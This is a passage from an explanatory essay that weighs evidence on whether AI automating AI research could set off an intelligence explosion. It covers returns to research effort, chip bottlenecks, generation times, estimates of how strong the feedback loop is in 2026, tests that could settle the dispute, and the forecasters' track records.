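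Toby Ord adds an important qualification. As Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out, an equation for efficiency describes a "labour explosion", in which the number of AI researchers soars but none of them has to become cleverer. He regards this as something like a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent. (His paper uses the letter r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which passes 1 at the same point as λ/β.)

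### What past research shows about r

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find is a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which includes the semiconductor research behind Moore's law. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) conclude from evidence in industries as different as farming and chip-making that steady progress requires ever more research effort. They cite similar results for software from Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho (2024) and from Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025). According to these studies, software progress would not accelerate by itself if the only feedback came from earlier discoveries making later ones easier.

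These results show that β is above zero, but it is above zero in both columns of the table. An explosion can happen even as ideas get harder to find, provided the supply of researchers grows faster than the difficulty. Each doubling of efficiency lets the company run twice as many AI researchers. With r at 1.25, the next doubling takes about 1.7 times as much research, so twice as many researchers are more than enough to keep up the pace. With r at 0.83, it takes about 2.3 times as much, so they are not enough. The decline in research productivity that Thorstad cites therefore can't refute an explosion until someone measures it against λ.

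Cunningham and colleagues estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. This works if both have been growing steadily. Each year, staff numbers at the leading AI companies have multiplied by two to three and the world's stock of AI chips by about 3.3, so they assume that research effort triples every year. For software efficiency, they use an estimate by Ho and colleagues that pre-training efficiency also triples every year. This gives an r of 1, on the boundary between the two kinds of growth.

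Other estimates of efficiency growth that they list would move r to either side of the boundary.

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | r, if research effort triples each year |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times (pre-training of the largest models) | 0.8 |
| 3 times (pre-training) | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times (all stages of training) | 1.1 |
| 10 times (all stages of training) | 2.1 |

Research effort is uncertain too. If it only doubled each year, the second row would give an r of about 1.6. The data are especially poor for models released since 2024, because companies have published little about the computing power they used. Researchers usually calculate efficiency as whatever improvement they can't attribute to extra computing power, so an error in the computing figures becomes an error in r.

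Even a precise estimate from historical data might not apply to automated research. These estimates come from years when people did most of the work and both staff and chips were increasing. In a software explosion, AI labour could increase a hundredfold while the stock of chips hardly changed.

### Research with a fixed stock of chips

Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing power for the final training of products and about 90% for experiments and other development work. If extra researchers can't make progress without more experiments, a shortage of chips will limit a software explosion.

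Economists call two inputs complements if adding more of one helps little without more of the other, and substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other. The table shows how much total research effort rises if labour increases while chips stay fixed. It gives labour and chips equal weight at the start, and uses elasticities of substitution (how easily one input replaces the other) of 0.5, 1 and 2.

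| Labour and chips are | 4 times the labour | 100 times the labour | A million times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complements (0.5) | 1.6 times the effort | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| In between (1) | 2 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| Substitutes (2) | 2.25 times | 30 times | about 250,000 times |

If labour and chips are complements, multiplying labour by a million can at most double research effort, so the feedback fades. If they are substitutes, a shortage of chips slows research but doesn't stop it. In the intermediate case, which economists call Cobb–Douglas, effort grows with the square root of labour.

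Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu examine both possibilities in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Researchers with more time might design experiments more carefully or choose better ones, and learn as much from fewer chips. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this from changes in the price of labour relative to computing power, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. Researchers don't yet know whether useful experiments have to get larger as the leading models do. If they do, a company with a fixed stock of chips can run fewer and fewer of them.

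The table shows another reason why the question is hard to answer from past data. With four times the labour, the three assumptions give results similar enough that ordinary measurement error could hide the difference. With a million times the labour, the results differ by a factor of more than 100,000, but no company has ever had such an increase.

A fixed stock of chips also raises the threshold for r. In the Cobb–Douglas case, doubling the labour multiplies research effort by only 1.41. An r measured while staff and chips were both growing would therefore have to exceed 2, because an r of 1 would give only half the feedback needed. The highest estimate for efficiency growth just reaches 2.

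Chips also matter because, as Hans Gundlach and colleagues found, past improvements in software have helped large models more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version of this with the formula C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is software efficiency and T is the computing power for training. If T stays at 10, raising A from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, but better software has no further effect until the company gets more chips. But companies may have favoured methods for large models because they expected their computing power to keep growing. If so, they might find different methods if chips became scarce.

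A third limit is that AI may improve only part of the software, as AlphaEvolve did. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates and then stalls because of the parts AI can't improve. They think AI is likely to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as in making finished models run faster, and less with the basic design of models, where testing an idea takes many.

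But the supply of chips can grow, because better models earn a company more money to spend on computing power and data. Tom Davidson and colleagues include this reinvestment in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a 2026 working paper. They find that automated research can offset diminishing returns because discoveries in one field help research in another and economic growth pays for more research.

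In Cunningham and colleagues' version, the strengths of these loops add up. For example, a software loop with a strength of 0.6 can't sustain acceleration alone. But if extra revenue adds 0.3 because it pays for larger training runs and more data, and 0.2 because it pays for more research computing, the total is 1.1 and growth accelerates. It can accelerate only as fast as factories can supply the extra chips.

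### How short a generation can get

In the growth equation, a discovery speeds up research immediately. In practice, a company has to build and test an improvement before the next generation of AI can benefit from it. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and shows that it determines whether growth can be singular.

Suppose each generation takes three months and its ability is the square of the previous generation's. Starting from 2, ability reaches 65,536 after one year and about 10⁷⁷ after two. This is far faster than exponential growth, but ability is finite at every date because only a finite number of generations fit into any period. Now suppose each generation adds only one unit of ability but takes half as long as the last. If the first takes three months, infinitely many generations fit into six months, and ability passes every finite level before the six months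 end.

Ord proves that growth in such a model is singular only if the generation times shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite and ability has no upper limit. If the generation times don't shrink fast enough, no increase in the gain from each generation can make up for it. Shrinking doubling times are therefore not a reliable sign of singular growth. In the first example, ability doubles more times in each generation than in the last, but every generation still takes three months.

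Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to approach zero. An AI system can revise the software around a model in seconds, but improving pre-training takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-printing technology could take decades. The fastest loops affect only a small part of what makes a good AI researcher, so he expects them to run out of improvements soon unless something else changes too.

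He considers it plausible that an explosion would have several phases. Progress would be exponential at first, at the pace of human research, then super-exponential as AI shortens the generation time. Once generations can't get any shorter, growth would become exponential again, at a much faster rate, and then level off near some limit on ability.

A minimum generation time rules out infinity but still allows enormous change. The worked case with r at 1.25 illustrates this if each generation doubles efficiency, the first takes a year and none can take less than three months. Generations then get shorter for 20 doublings, which multiply efficiency by about a million over 11 years. After that, efficiency still doubles every three months until something else limits it. Ord also notes that AI could be dangerous without any super-exponential growth, because even a constant tenfold acceleration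 would bring a decade's progress every year.

His result means that no measurement over a few years can prove or rule out singular growth, because that depends on the whole future course of the feedback. A loop could be weak now and become strong later, or the reverse. An r above 1 today is evidence for an explosion, but it doesn't establish how long one would last.

A measure of machine ability may also go to infinity without intelligence doing so. If a machine goes from one mistake in 100 tasks to one in 10,000 and then to none, the average number of tasks between mistakes goes to infinity, although the success rate rises only from 99% to 100%. Ord thinks METR's time horizon is somewhat similar, since an infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task METR uses. A machine with an infinite horizon might still learn slowly or lack originality. Software efficiency has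 the same weakness as a measure of intelligence, because a company could make its models cheaper and cheaper to train without making them good at work that no computer can grade.

### How strong the loop is in 2026

In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the loop's current strength by multiplying three numbers. The first is r, which they set at 1. The second is how much more capable a model becomes when software efficiency rises, and the third is how much more research a company can do with a more capable model. If the product is above 1, AI progress can keep accelerating without more staff or chips.

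The second number rests on the assumption that doubling software efficiency helps a model as much as doubling its training compute. Epoch's data then imply that each doubling adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score. The loop can therefore sustain itself if 4.5 extra points double a company's research effort, an increase of roughly 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so on this estimate Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

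The third number is the least certain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in the spring is very likely an overestimate, but they used it as their starting point. They spread the gain over the 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. That gives about 9% a point, or a loop strength of 0.56. They conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining but seemed to be getting stronger.

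The table repeats their calculation with other gains in research effort over the same 16 points.

| Gain in research effort | Gain per ECI point | Strength of the loop | How much stronger it would have to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 times | 2.7% | 0.18 | 5.6 times |
| 2 times | 4.3% | 0.28 | 3.6 times |
| 4 times | 8.7% | 0.56 | 1.8 times |
| 12 times | 15.5% | 1.01 | just strong enough |

The first row uses Redwood Research's guess at the real gain in labour at Anthropic, and the last uses Anthropic staff's estimate for the company's newest internal model. That model probably scores higher than Opus 4.8, in which case the last row overstates the feedback, because the gain should be spread over more than 16 points. Both rows also count a gain in labour as a gain in all research effort, including experiments.

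The result is just as sensitive to r. If software efficiency has grown tenfold a year instead of threefold, r is 2.1 and a fourfold gain gives a loop strength of about 1.2. So the conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining depends on which published estimate of past progress we use, as well as on how much AI helps today.

An average over 16 points can also hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each would have added about 17%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a comparison they cite, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025.

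Their model offers a second way to estimate the third number. Older data from Epoch imply that one extra ECI point is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of a model. If a company divides its money sensibly, each extra point raises total research effort by that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. For a point to raise research effort by 15%, that share would have to be about half if a point is worth 30% more copies, or 100% if it is worth 15% more. No company publishes this share, but it may be rising fast, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

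A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a great deal. Turing's formula for a nuclear pile applies here too. If staff and chips keep growing steadily, a loop with a strength of 0.5 eventually makes software progress at least 1/(1 − 0.5), or two, times as fast as it would be without the loop. At 0.56, the factor is at least 2.3. A fairly strong loop would therefore produce a doubled pace, like the one at Anthropic, even if it were too weak to run away.

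### Why Naam and Cotra disagree

Ramez Naam estimates that the loop must become five to ten times stronger, while Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a factor of 1.8 would be enough. But if Redwood's guess is right and the real gain was only 1.55 times, the Cunningham formula gives a factor in Naam's range. Much of the apparent disagreement could therefore come from how much each side trusts staff's reports of their own productivity.

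Naam gives more weight to records of completed work. OpenAI's models finished, without help, 86% of the research tasks that would have taken a person less than 15 minutes. The length of task they could complete 80% of the time was about the same in July as the average for the year so far. Anthropic reported that its AI led or collaborated on more than 90% of research tasks but completed none on its own. Naam concludes that models are far from carrying out research projects that take people weeks.

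If a project consisted of 20 such short tasks and a single failure ruined it, a model that succeeded at 86% of them would finish only 5% of projects. A single failure is less likely to ruin a real project, because a model can notice a mistake or a person can correct it. The feedback loop doesn't require full autonomy, because an assistant that needs help every hour still adds to research effort if it saves more time than it takes up. Naam's data are strong evidence that AI can't yet replace researchers, but weaker evidence about how much faster researchers work with it.

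He expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, but he doubts that this would lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough, because he expects each further gain to be harder to get. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similar conclusion by comparing AI progress with research spending. They found that progress had accelerated but that each unit of it cost more than the last, and they inferred from their own model of self-improvement that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely. But rising costs are compatible with r above 1, so the finding doesn't show which side of the threshold AI research is on.

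Ajeya Cotra draws nearly the opposite conclusion from METR's findings. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, asks how much AI must have helped Anthropic's researchers if the company's overall progress has doubled. Her answer has three steps:

1. Progress comes from better software and from more computing power for training. If only the software part has accelerated, it must have sped up by more than the total, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. She widens this to between 2 and 3 because METR's estimate is uncertain.
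2. Software progress requires both labour and experiments. If they matter equally and combine according to the Cobb–Douglas formula, labour must have increased by the square of the acceleration, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Since the acceleration has already lasted several months, the increase needed to maintain it must be higher by now, perhaps about 10 times.

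Cotra stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower. She describes a tenfold uplift as like giving every researcher ten days of work for each day that passes outside. This is worth far more than hiring ten times as many people, who would duplicate one another's work. She is surprised by how closely her answer matches the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. But METR considered those reports very weak evidence, so the match adds little support.

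The first step depends on how much of the earlier progress came from software. If software supplied two-thirds of it, doubling total progress requires software progress to be 2.5 times as fast, and if it supplied half, 3 times. The second step is much more sensitive to its assumptions. If labour had a weight of one-third instead of one-half, the same acceleration of 2 to 3 times would require 8 to 27 times as much labour. If labour and chips were complements, as in the first row of the table on chips, no amount of extra labour could have more than doubled software progress. So if METR is right that AI caused most of the acceleration, that is some evidence against the most severe form of the chip bottleneck, though weaker evidence if AI also reduced the computing power that experiments needed.

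Cotra then warns that the acceleration could compound, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Compounding depends on how much more the next models will add, which has to be assumed, because a tenfold uplift measures only how much AI helps now. Her third step gives a reason for caution, since the uplift has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace.

In the formula that Cunningham and colleagues use, with Cotra's equal weights for labour and chips, ten times the labour gives only about 3.2 times the research effort. Spread over 16 ECI points, that is about 7% a point and a loop strength of 0.47, which is enough to double the pace but not to sustain an acceleration. Her warning would be justified if the most recent gains were much larger per point than this average. If the newest internal model helps Anthropic's staff twice as much as Mythos 5 did, then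 with the same weights the two models would have to be within about two ECI points of each other for the loop to sustain itself.

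## Observations that would settle the dispute

Cotra and Naam disagree partly because they rely on indirect evidence, such as staff polls and records of completed tasks. The table lists five more direct tests for which the two sides predict different results. The dates assume that an AI company agrees to take part.

| Question | Test | Sceptics predict | Believers predict | What could mislead | When |
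|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is machine intelligence rising? | Give old and new models an unseen kind of task on release day, with equal budgets and no preparation | Hardly any gain | A clear gain, with less practice needed | Training on similar tasks; better software around the new model | At any major release |
| Do machines contribute to the rise? | Take AI away from randomly chosen research projects, or go back to last year's model | Projects slow down a little | Projects slow down a lot | Staff who have lost the habit of working without AI | Within about six months |
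| Can they contribute without direction? | Let an AI choose, run and finish a research programme, and have experts judge it blind | It picks poor questions | It matches a human team | Unreported failures; hidden human choices | 2027 or 2028 |
| Does the contribution compound? | Measure how much each generation gains when training compute stays the same | Gains shrink even as AI does more of the research | Gains hold up or grow | Extra staff; training data written by larger models | After three or four generations, perhaps 2028 |
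| Does the contribution compound? | Time each generation, from one model starting research to its successor starting | The time stops shrinking early | The time keeps shrinking | Overlapping training runs; release dates | After three or four generations, perhaps 2028 |

### Tasks that nobody has prepared for

An independent group would have to keep several kinds of task secret and use a new kind to test each model a company releases. The previous model would have to attempt the same tasks, because some kinds are harder than others. Suppose last year's model solves 20% of the tasks and this year's solves 45%. Next year the group uses a harder kind, and this year's model solves 8% while its successor solves 30%. The scores are lower in the second test, but the odds of success rose 4.9-fold, compared with 3.3-fold in the first, so the second improvement was larger.

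A larger budget can also raise a model's score by letting it make more attempts. The testers should therefore fix the budget, use one harness for every model, and repeat the test with a larger budget. If the new model scores higher only by spending ten times as much, it may be no better at learning. To assess intelligence in Chollet's sense, they should also measure how much practice each model needs to reach a given score. A company could still have trained its model on material similar to the test by chance, and only a search of the training data would reveal that.

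Some of the tasks should require judgement, since the sceptics' case is strongest there. METR could repeat its November judgement tasks with 2027 models, which would give the first measured trend in such work.

### Taking the AI away

A randomised trial needs more projects to detect a smaller effect. Suppose two-thirds of research projects take between half and twice the typical time. By the usual statistical standards, a company would need about 16 projects with AI and 16 without to have a good chance of detecting a doubling in the pace of research. To detect a 30% increase, it would need about 110 of each.

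Few companies would give up AI on 110 projects. Researchers who have relied on AI for a year may also be slower without it than they were before they had it, which would exaggerate its contribution. Going back to last year's model avoids most of this problem, because staff keep their tools and habits.

It also measures how much more research each new model makes possible, which matters most for compounding. Cunningham and colleagues' estimates imply that the loop sustains itself if every 4.5 extra ECI points double research effort. Models gain about 14 points a year, so this year's model would have to multiply research effort by between eight and nine compared with last year's, or by about three if r is 2 instead of 1. Redwood Research's guess about Mythos Preview implies a yearly gain of only about 1.5 times. Even a small trial could distinguish a ninefold gain from a 1.5-fold one.

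The main difficulty is that projects share chips. A team with a better model may finish sooner only because it runs experiments on chips that slower teams leave idle. If every team had that model, they would have to queue for chips. The company could prevent this by giving each group of teams a fixed allowance of chips, but it would then have fewer independent groups to compare.

### Comparing generations

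To compare generations, a company would train models with each generation's methods and the same computing power. It would also record how much research went into each set of methods. Suppose staff and chips stay constant while AI's share of the research rises from a quarter to a half and then to nine-tenths. If training efficiency doubles in each generation, AI has kept up with the growing difficulty of finding improvements. If efficiency improves 2-fold, then 1.6-fold, then 1.3-fold, the feedback from self-improvement is weakening.

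Training on text written by a larger model can distort this comparison. If the company leaves out the computing power used to produce the text, it overstates how efficiently the new model was trained. Small test runs understate progress because they don't show improvements that help only large models.

Much of the necessary data already exists. According to Zvi, Anthropic gave METR historical figures on the efficiency of its algorithms, its spending on running AI agents, and the progress it credited to particular employees.

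Ord's result about singular growth concerns generation time, meaning the time a model needs to help produce its successor. To measure it, a tester would have to know which model did research for which. The Indian Express reports that the three unreleased Anthropic models in METR's analysis finished training in July, August to September, and September to October. If the training runs overlapped, the model finished in July can have done little of the work on the one finished in September, and the month or two between finishing dates would not be the generation time.

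The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its model for a similar reason. In August 2026 it added the training that a company needs to do before it can benefit from better software, which made very fast explosions less likely in the model (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

### Research without human direction

In one test, a company would give an AI a supply of chips and one broad aim, such as a better model for the same training cost. The AI would choose the questions, run the experiments and decide which ideas to abandon. A human team would get the same chips and aim. Judges would then assess both sets of methods without knowing which came from the AI, and the company would train a larger model with each set to see which worked better.

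A company testing whether an AI can develop a better method alone would have to announce beforehand how many times it would run the test. If it ran 50 AI programmes and published the best, people would have done the selecting, which is a large part of research. A single success would show that an AI can do this, but the success rate would show whether a company could rely on it. Even a high success rate would not show whether the next cycle of improvement went any faster.

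### Why outsiders cannot run most of the tests

Anyone can give unseen tasks to a released model, and METR's count of new discoveries in mathematics and cyber security uses public records. The other tests require access to unreleased models, data on training costs and the power to decide which team uses which AI. METR had enough access to Anthropic's data and staff to compare generations of models, but not to run a randomised trial. Anthropic also withheld a small amount of relevant information that it considered too sensitive to share even with METR.

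Governments could require companies to disclose more. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, propose permanent auditors inside AI companies. The research institute GovAI, summarising the paper, says companies should report how much of their research AI does, how fast their models improve, how they divide research spending, and how they use AI in high-stakes research decisions. With this information for several generations of models, auditors could check whether gains were growing or shrinking. They would still need the company's consent, or a legal order, to take AI away from its staff.

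Companies could easily make some useful disclosures. Redwood Research asked Anthropic to publish the wording of its productivity survey, how long staff spent on their answers, and its leaders' own estimates. Anthropic's worry about helping competitors is a good reason to keep methods secret, but a company could publish the size of each generation's gain without revealing how it was achieved.

### The thresholds already announced

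Cotra explains that Anthropic's safety policy of July 2026 sets two conditions for "dramatic acceleration". The company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to its research, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

The size of the speed-up can depend on the baseline. Suppose Anthropic gained 14 points a year during METR's comparison period but had earlier sustained 17 points a year without much help from AI. A pace of 27 points a year would be 1.9 times METR's baseline but only 1.6 times the policy's baseline of 17.

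Missing this threshold would count against an explosion if AI were doing most of Anthropic's research by then, but would mean little if AI's share had stayed at about a quarter. Crossing it wouldn't establish an explosion, because a self-improvement loop too weak to sustain itself can still double the pace. The threshold is more useful as a trigger for precautions, which is its intended purpose.

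The AI Futures Project defines two of its markers by what a company would prefer. With an Automated Coder, the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. With a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. No company is likely to face either choice, so outsiders would have to infer its preference from something they can measure. A third marker, the Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), is better than top experts at virtually every task.

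The group's simplest forecast uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift at the leading companies was 2, and that the part above 1 doubled every five months. At that rate the uplift would reach 3 in January 2027, 5 in June 2027 and 20, his threshold for an Automated Coder, in May 2028. The early figures are the most useful because a careful trial could contradict them within months.

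If no SAR arrives in 2027, the group's forecast will have failed, but an explosion could still follow a later arrival. Good's argument would be damaged much more if a company built one and the company's progress did not accelerate over the next few years, because AI would then be doing the designing without the feedback that Good expected.

OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 would be weaker evidence, whether met or missed. Companies often miss their own deadlines, and OpenAI will probably judge for itself whether it has met this one. Repeated misses would count against the premise that AI will take over research, but they would not be evidence of what happens after it does. A delay might also be deliberate. The AI Futures Project assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown in its forecasts. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower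 development, and The Indian Express lists OpenAI among the call's supporters.

### Claims that no result could refute

No test in the table could refute Searle, because he granted in advance that computers might produce any result. Floridi's account also becomes irrefutable if its defenders attribute every success to tidy surroundings, even at tasks that nobody adapted for machines. A sceptic could also always find human direction in automated research, since people built the first machine and chose its aim. To make that objection testable, the sceptic has to say in advance which human decisions count.

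Believers can also protect their view from contrary evidence. If they say only that an explosion will happen eventually, its absence so far never proves them wrong. Chalmers predicts an explosion only "absent defeaters", so his claim survives if none comes after a ban or a loss of interest. They can use Turing's comparison with a nuclear pile to explain any disappointing result, by saying that the loop of self-improvement is still just below the threshold. That defence fails only if measurements show that the loop is not getting stronger as the models improve.

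Claims with numbers are much easier to test. Naam's estimate that the feedback must become five to ten times stronger to sustain itself would be wrong if a trial found that it is already close to doing so. Thorstad's expectation of diminishing returns would be in doubt if several generations of AI brought equal or growing gains with the same staff and chips.

### What experts expect

In a 2017 email survey, machine learning researchers who had published in 2015 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading conferences, judged the chance that "the intelligence explosion argument is broadly correct". Of those who answered, 29% chose "likely" or "quite likely", 21% "about even", and 50% "unlikely" or "quite unlikely". Today's language models did not yet exist, and we can't tell from the answers which step of the argument the doubters rejected.

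For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who agreed. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. All but two were willing to discuss an explosion as its natural consequence, though they disagreed about when it would come and how fast it would be. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers.

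These interviews are better evidence of how researchers reason than of how many agree. Field and colleagues found 15 participants through publications and workshops related to self-improving AI, and the other 10 through personal contacts and recommendations. Their definition of an explosion also included both the ever-faster building of successors and "exponential growth", so participants may have had different kinds of growth in mind. Seventeen participants thought companies or governments would increasingly keep the most capable research models to themselves, which would make independent tests harder.

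In a September 2026 paper, Chan, Winter and colleagues call an intelligence explosion uncertain and say that hardware shortages, work that is hard to automate, and diminishing returns could slow or prevent it. The paper's 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) notes that Pachocki and Clark signed in a personal capacity.

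They also give figures, which 董 reports in *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*. Studies of three areas of AI research put r at roughly 1.2 to 1.9. If AI took over all the research and r stayed in that range, progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half. But with a fixed stock of chips, and equal weights for labour and chips, r may have to exceed 2. Unless the studies already allowed for this, even their highest figure would be too low. The list of signatories shows that prominent researchers take an explosion seriously, but not what share of the field agrees with them.

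METR's report on Anthropic then changed several forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all came to expect a SAR in 2027, and put the chance of TED-AI arriving before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Eli Lifland's median date for a SAR had previously been around 2030. Paul Christiano, the best-known defender of gradual change, now expects very rapid progress very soon, according to Zvi, who writes the blog thezvi. Zvi himself puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50% and thinks some people are overreacting.

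Lifland and colleagues used several methods, most of which pointed to 2027 and one to mid-2028. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the methods depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own figures. One method takes the group's older model and keeps only the simulated futures that match the acceleration METR estimated. Such an acceleration had a less than 4% chance in even the most aggressive version of that model, so the method keeps a small group of unusually fast futures, which are the wrong ones if METR's estimate is too high.

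### The forecasters' record

Believers have a long record of missed dates, beginning with Good's forecast for the twentieth century. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level intelligence in supercomputers by 2010, and ten years later he moved his date to 2040. These failures count against forecasts based on the expected power of computers, but neither Good's argument nor Moravec's required the date he chose. Vinge's range, 2005 to 2030, has not yet ended.

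More recently, sceptics have made the opposite mistake of underestimating progress. The forecasters who gave AI hardly any chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025 were wrong about a clearly defined test. Ryan Greenblatt's forecast of the speed-up in 2026 was only as high as the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have erred in both directions. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described AI taking over coding and then research during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. By November 2026, however, they thought, based on METR's findings, that the acceleration caused by AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

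Their dates have moved just as much. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* reported that the group had pushed back its forecasts for autonomous coding to the early 2030s and for superintelligence to 2034. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 because of faster progress in coding (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). By August, his median was November 2027. Lifland's was January 2030, with a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would not arrive until after October 2070.
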